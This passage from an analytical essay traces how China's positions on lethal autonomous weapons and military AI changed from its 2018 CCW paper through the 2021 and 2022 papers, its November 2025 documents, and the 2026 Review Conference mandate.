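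## What carried over into the 2021 paper and China's later positions?

In December 2021 China submitted another position paper to the CCW, this time to its Sixth Review Conference. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers military AI as a whole. It does not define LAWS, list the five characteristics or call for a ban, and it does not use the words "lethal" or "autonomous". China used the five characteristics again eight months later in a separate working paper, but to describe only the worst autonomous weapons.

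### Military AI in general, December 2021

In the 2021 paper, China makes proposals in eight areas. It begins with strategic security, asking countries, "especially major countries", to develop and use military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It worries that they will otherwise misjudge one another, let conflicts escalate and upset the global balance of power. On military policy, China accepts that countries will go on developing advanced weapons but says they should never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. In 2016 it had warned that LAWS would make war easier to start, and by 2021 it had a similar worry about AI in general.

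On law and ethics, China wants countries to ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, and to prevent misuse and the "indiscriminate effects caused by such behaviours". The 2021 paper attributes these effects to how people use a weapon, whereas the 2018 paper treated them as a feature of the weapon itself. The 2021 paper therefore does not single out any type of weapon as unacceptable.

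The paper comes closest to a rule on autonomous weapons in its passage on technological security. China demands that countries keep the relevant weapon systems under human control, but only that they make an effort to ensure "human suspension at any time". China doesn't explain which systems are relevant or how much control is enough. For example, an officer who chose a drone's launch time and search area, but can do nothing after launch, might still claim to be in control of it.

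On research and development, the 2021 paper asks countries to show "self-restraint", to build in human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, to train operators and to keep people ultimately responsible. Unlike the ban China proposed in 2018, the paper addresses development, but it only appeals for restraint, and each government can decide how much to show.

On risk, China advises regulating military AI by tiers and categories, though it doesn't describe the tiers. It also advises avoiding the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences, and limiting proliferation. In the last two areas, rule-making and international cooperation, China wants a universal regime, more help for developing countries, and an end to "overstretching the notion of national security", which is probably a complaint about American restrictions on technology exports.

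The technology news site The Next Web complained that the paper made "absolutely no mention" of restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The complaint is right about most of the weapons the site was worried about, because the paper's demand for human control does not rule out a machine that selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. But it is slightly too strong, because a weapon that escaped human control altogether would go against the paper. Even that weapon would break no new rule, since the paper isn't binding.

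Other readers paid more attention to China's image. Megha Pardhi, a research analyst quoted by The Next Web, thought China wanted to "be seen as a responsible state" and might be worried that it was falling behind other powers. Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a summary from an Indian think tank, also describes the proposal as an attempt to look responsible. It adds that countries should "perhaps eschew the weaponization of AI", which goes further than China's paper. China mentions people's worries about weaponisation but never asks countries to give it up, and it assumes they will develop advanced weapons.

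### Did the 2018 paper shape the 2021 paper?

Both papers treat human-machine interaction as a safeguard, call for caution, warn about indiscriminate harm and protect the development of AI. Two of the 2021 demands also reverse two of the five characteristics from 2018. The demand for human control rules out autonomy as China defined it in 2018, and the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time rules out one that is impossible to terminate. These similarities could suggest that China turned part of its description of a bad weapon into requirements for a good one.

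The 2021 paper may have taken this wording from the 2018 paper, but there were other possible sources. The guiding principles that the GGE agreed on in August 2018 already included human responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle and protection for "peaceful uses" of the technology. The 2021 paper defends the right to "technological progress and peaceful uses", which is closer to the GGE's phrase than to China's 2018 sentence about AI development. Many delegations had also discussed stop buttons. A Chinese diplomat could have written most of the 2021 paper using language common in the GGE, without consulting the 2018 paper.

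China did not cite the 2018 paper in 2021, but this proves little, because it also did not cite the paper in 2022, when it repeated the five characteristics almost word for word. That list is distinctive and hard to find elsewhere, so the link between 2018 and 2022 is secure. The 2021 paper contains nothing as distinctive. It shares some of the 2018 paper's concerns, but one would expect that of two statements by the same government. Whether the 2018 paper shaped the 2021 paper remains unproven, and better evidence would be a draft, an official's account of the writing, or a similarly distinctive passage in both.

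### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons, August 2022

In its August 2022 working paper for the GGE, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. The five characteristics now described the unacceptable category, with only small changes, such as "indiscriminate killing" in place of indiscriminate effect.

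This was a bigger change than the nearly identical wording suggests. In 2018 a weapon under human control was not a LAWS, so a discussion of LAWS had no reason to cover it. In 2022 such a weapon could be an acceptable autonomous weapon, and China wanted states to regulate it. China also said that the two categories would not hamper further discussion of how to define LAWS. The five characteristics therefore no longer set the limits of the whole subject, and China left those limits open.

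The 2022 paper also tied the ban to the description, which China had kept separate in April 2018. It suggested that states "could consider" a legal instrument to prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, again following the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The paper did not repeat that the ban would cover only use, but China may still have intended that limit, since the laser protocol itself does not ban development or production. China also encouraged states to work out "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, in effect admitting that its descriptions of these two were too vague to apply.

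In 2022 China said an acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous but had to be "always under human control". People had to be able to use it reliably and suspend it at any time, and it had to comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The suspension requirement was stricter than in 2021, when China had only asked for efforts to make suspension possible.

The rules China proposed for acceptable weapons were much looser than its conditions for counting a weapon as acceptable. It wanted countries to reduce risks and regulate by tiers, as in 2021, but to choose the specific measures based on their national situations. Countries would share experience internationally through case studies and workshops. The rules would therefore differ from state to state, which had been one of China's complaints about national weapons reviews in 2016.

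China gave military reasons for not going further. It described a "killing chain", the steps by which an armed force observes a situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts. A weapon may be autonomous in some of these steps without being indiscriminate, so China argued that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defence. China saw no humanitarian concern if autonomy plays no part in the killing chain, as in a reconnaissance drone. This is reasonable for a drone that only takes photographs, but harder to accept for one that passes a list of targets to a gun crew, because its mistakes could lead the crew to kill the wrong people.

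China was also more hopeful about the technology in the 2021 paper than it had been before. In 2016 and 2018 it had doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians. In 2021 it said that military AI should help reduce casualties among soldiers and protect civilians. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns uncontrolled weapons and the second concerns military AI in general, but China's emphasis had moved towards what armies might gain.

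China defended the word "lethal", which several delegations had come to see as unhelpful. It said that a discussion without the word would go against the purpose of the CCW. It also asked the GGE to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. It attached no rules to these distinctions, but a state could use them in a negotiation to argue for exempting, say, a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

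### Weapons that fit neither category

Many weapons fall into neither the unacceptable nor the acceptable category. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so one that lacks any of them is not prohibited. It must still meet several conditions at once to count as acceptable.

All the weapons at issue are lethal, but they may have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which gives sixteen combinations. Only the combination with all four is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon must lack autonomy, impossibility of termination and indiscriminate killing. China did not specify whether it may evolve, so at most two combinations are acceptable. By this rough count, at least thirteen combinations are neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Some of them hardly describe a real weapon, such as one that people control throughout but cannot stop, but others describe weapons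 that armies might well want.

The examples below are illustrations, and China did not classify them itself.

| Weapon | Unacceptable? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects targets while an operator supervises it and can stop it | No | Yes, if it also complies with humanitarian law |
| Loitering munition that tells tanks from buses and that nobody can control after launch | No, it distinguishes targets | No, it is outside human control |
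| The same munition with a timer that disarms it after an hour | No, it distinguishes targets | No, people cannot suspend it |
| Drone that an operator controls until it enters a jammed area, where it attacks alone | No, people control part of the task | No, people do not always control it |

The loitering munition is the most important of these cases, because a weapon that distinguishes targets outside human control is close to what armies might build for battlefields where signals are jammed. China offered no third category for it. A state could arrive at a broad ban by prohibiting every weapon that fails the test for acceptable ones. If it instead accepted every weapon outside the prohibition, the promise that acceptable weapons are always under human control would mean little.

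Neither solution fits the text well, because China limited the prohibition to weapons with all five characteristics and also set conditions that acceptable weapons must meet. In practice the second seems more likely, because countries would choose their own measures, and a government that had built such a munition could argue that the decision to launch it was enough control.

Under the 2021 paper, relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", so the munition should not exist, or at least should not be used. Yet the only prohibition China proposed in 2022 does not cover it. China used one test for prohibited weapons and a different one for permitted weapons, so a weapon could be neither. The campaign group Article 36 had avoided this problem by using human control as its single standard.

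### China's position in November 2025

China published two documents that bear on the subject on 27 November 2025. The first is a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Its passage on military AI calls for people to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". Such actions are much the same danger as the "breakaway from human control" that worried China in 2018. The passage cites the 2021 paper but does not include the five characteristics, a ban, or the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

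The white paper, from China's State Council Information Office, is more specific about treaties in other fields than about one on military AI. It calls a legally binding instrument the "fundamental solution" to an arms race in outer space, for which China and Russia have had a draft treaty since 2008. On cyber security, it encourages new legal instruments when conditions permit. On military AI, it supports only an inclusive "international mechanism" and a governance framework with broad consensus. Such a framework could include a treaty, but a government eager for a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have mentioned one here. The same passage says that China will not join an AI arms race and will keep modernising its forces with AI, in line with global military trends.

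The second document was a working paper for the annual meeting of CCW parties, but it came too late to influence the meeting, which had taken place from 12 to 14 November. Much of it concerns landmines and China's support for the treaty. On LAWS, China (2025) called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and supported further GGE discussions, with "substantive progress as soon as possible". The paper again cited the 2021 paper and left out the five characteristics.

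Neither document withdraws the 2018 description or offers another. In this series of papers, China last set out the five characteristics in August 2022. Their omission from these two documents is weak evidence that China has changed its mind, because a white paper on all of arms control has little room for a weapons definition and the CCW paper mostly describes China's general record. The omission does show that China now prefers to present its position through the broader 2021 paper.

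### The GGE's draft text

By late 2025 other governments wanted to move from discussion to negotiation. The GGE had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and its Dutch chair had been developing them in a rolling text since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research, a group that monitors the talks, counted 76 countries that held this position, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority, in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

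In its November 2025 paper, China did not say whether it considered the text a good basis. It supported "continuing" the discussions, which could mean negotiating soon or talking for several more years. Automated Decision Research does not name China among the most frequent speakers at either GGE session in 2026, but it names Russia and the United States, which opposed binding rules, both times. China could support a text without speaking often, but its absence from that list fits the lack of urgency that Bode and colleagues had noticed earlier.

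China would also find the draft hard to accept without changes if it still held to its 2018 description, because the draft's description covers weapons whether or not they learn or attack indiscriminately. China could accept that scope and still argue, as it did in 2022, that only weapons with all five characteristics should be prohibited. It would then be using its two categories to argue about which rules the instrument should contain, instead of which weapons it should cover.

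### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what came next. In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, an article from a newsletter on the laws of war, Løvold (2026) took the 163 votes for a resolution at the UN in New York on 29 October as a sign of broad support for controls on AI weapons. That total does not show how China voted, and a state that supported the resolution could still resist a treaty in Geneva.

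The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its planned end into the morning of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, states had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the wording of the GGE's existing mandate, so accepting it would have changed very little.

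Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions on the wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up the text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so the timetable, at least, is faster than it wanted.

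Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the result and does not mention China. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names both countries as examples of the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement. This suggests China was not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that China pushed for a treaty. Once Russia had refused to negotiate, any other government with doubts could stay quiet and get the same result.

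The 2026 mandate falls well short of what the Chinese delegation called for in April 2018. It includes no commitment to negotiate, no promise of a protocol and no mention of a prohibition, though China could still pursue any of these under it. Because the group works by consensus, China could also hold out for a prohibition limited to weapons with the five characteristics, or block a broader one.
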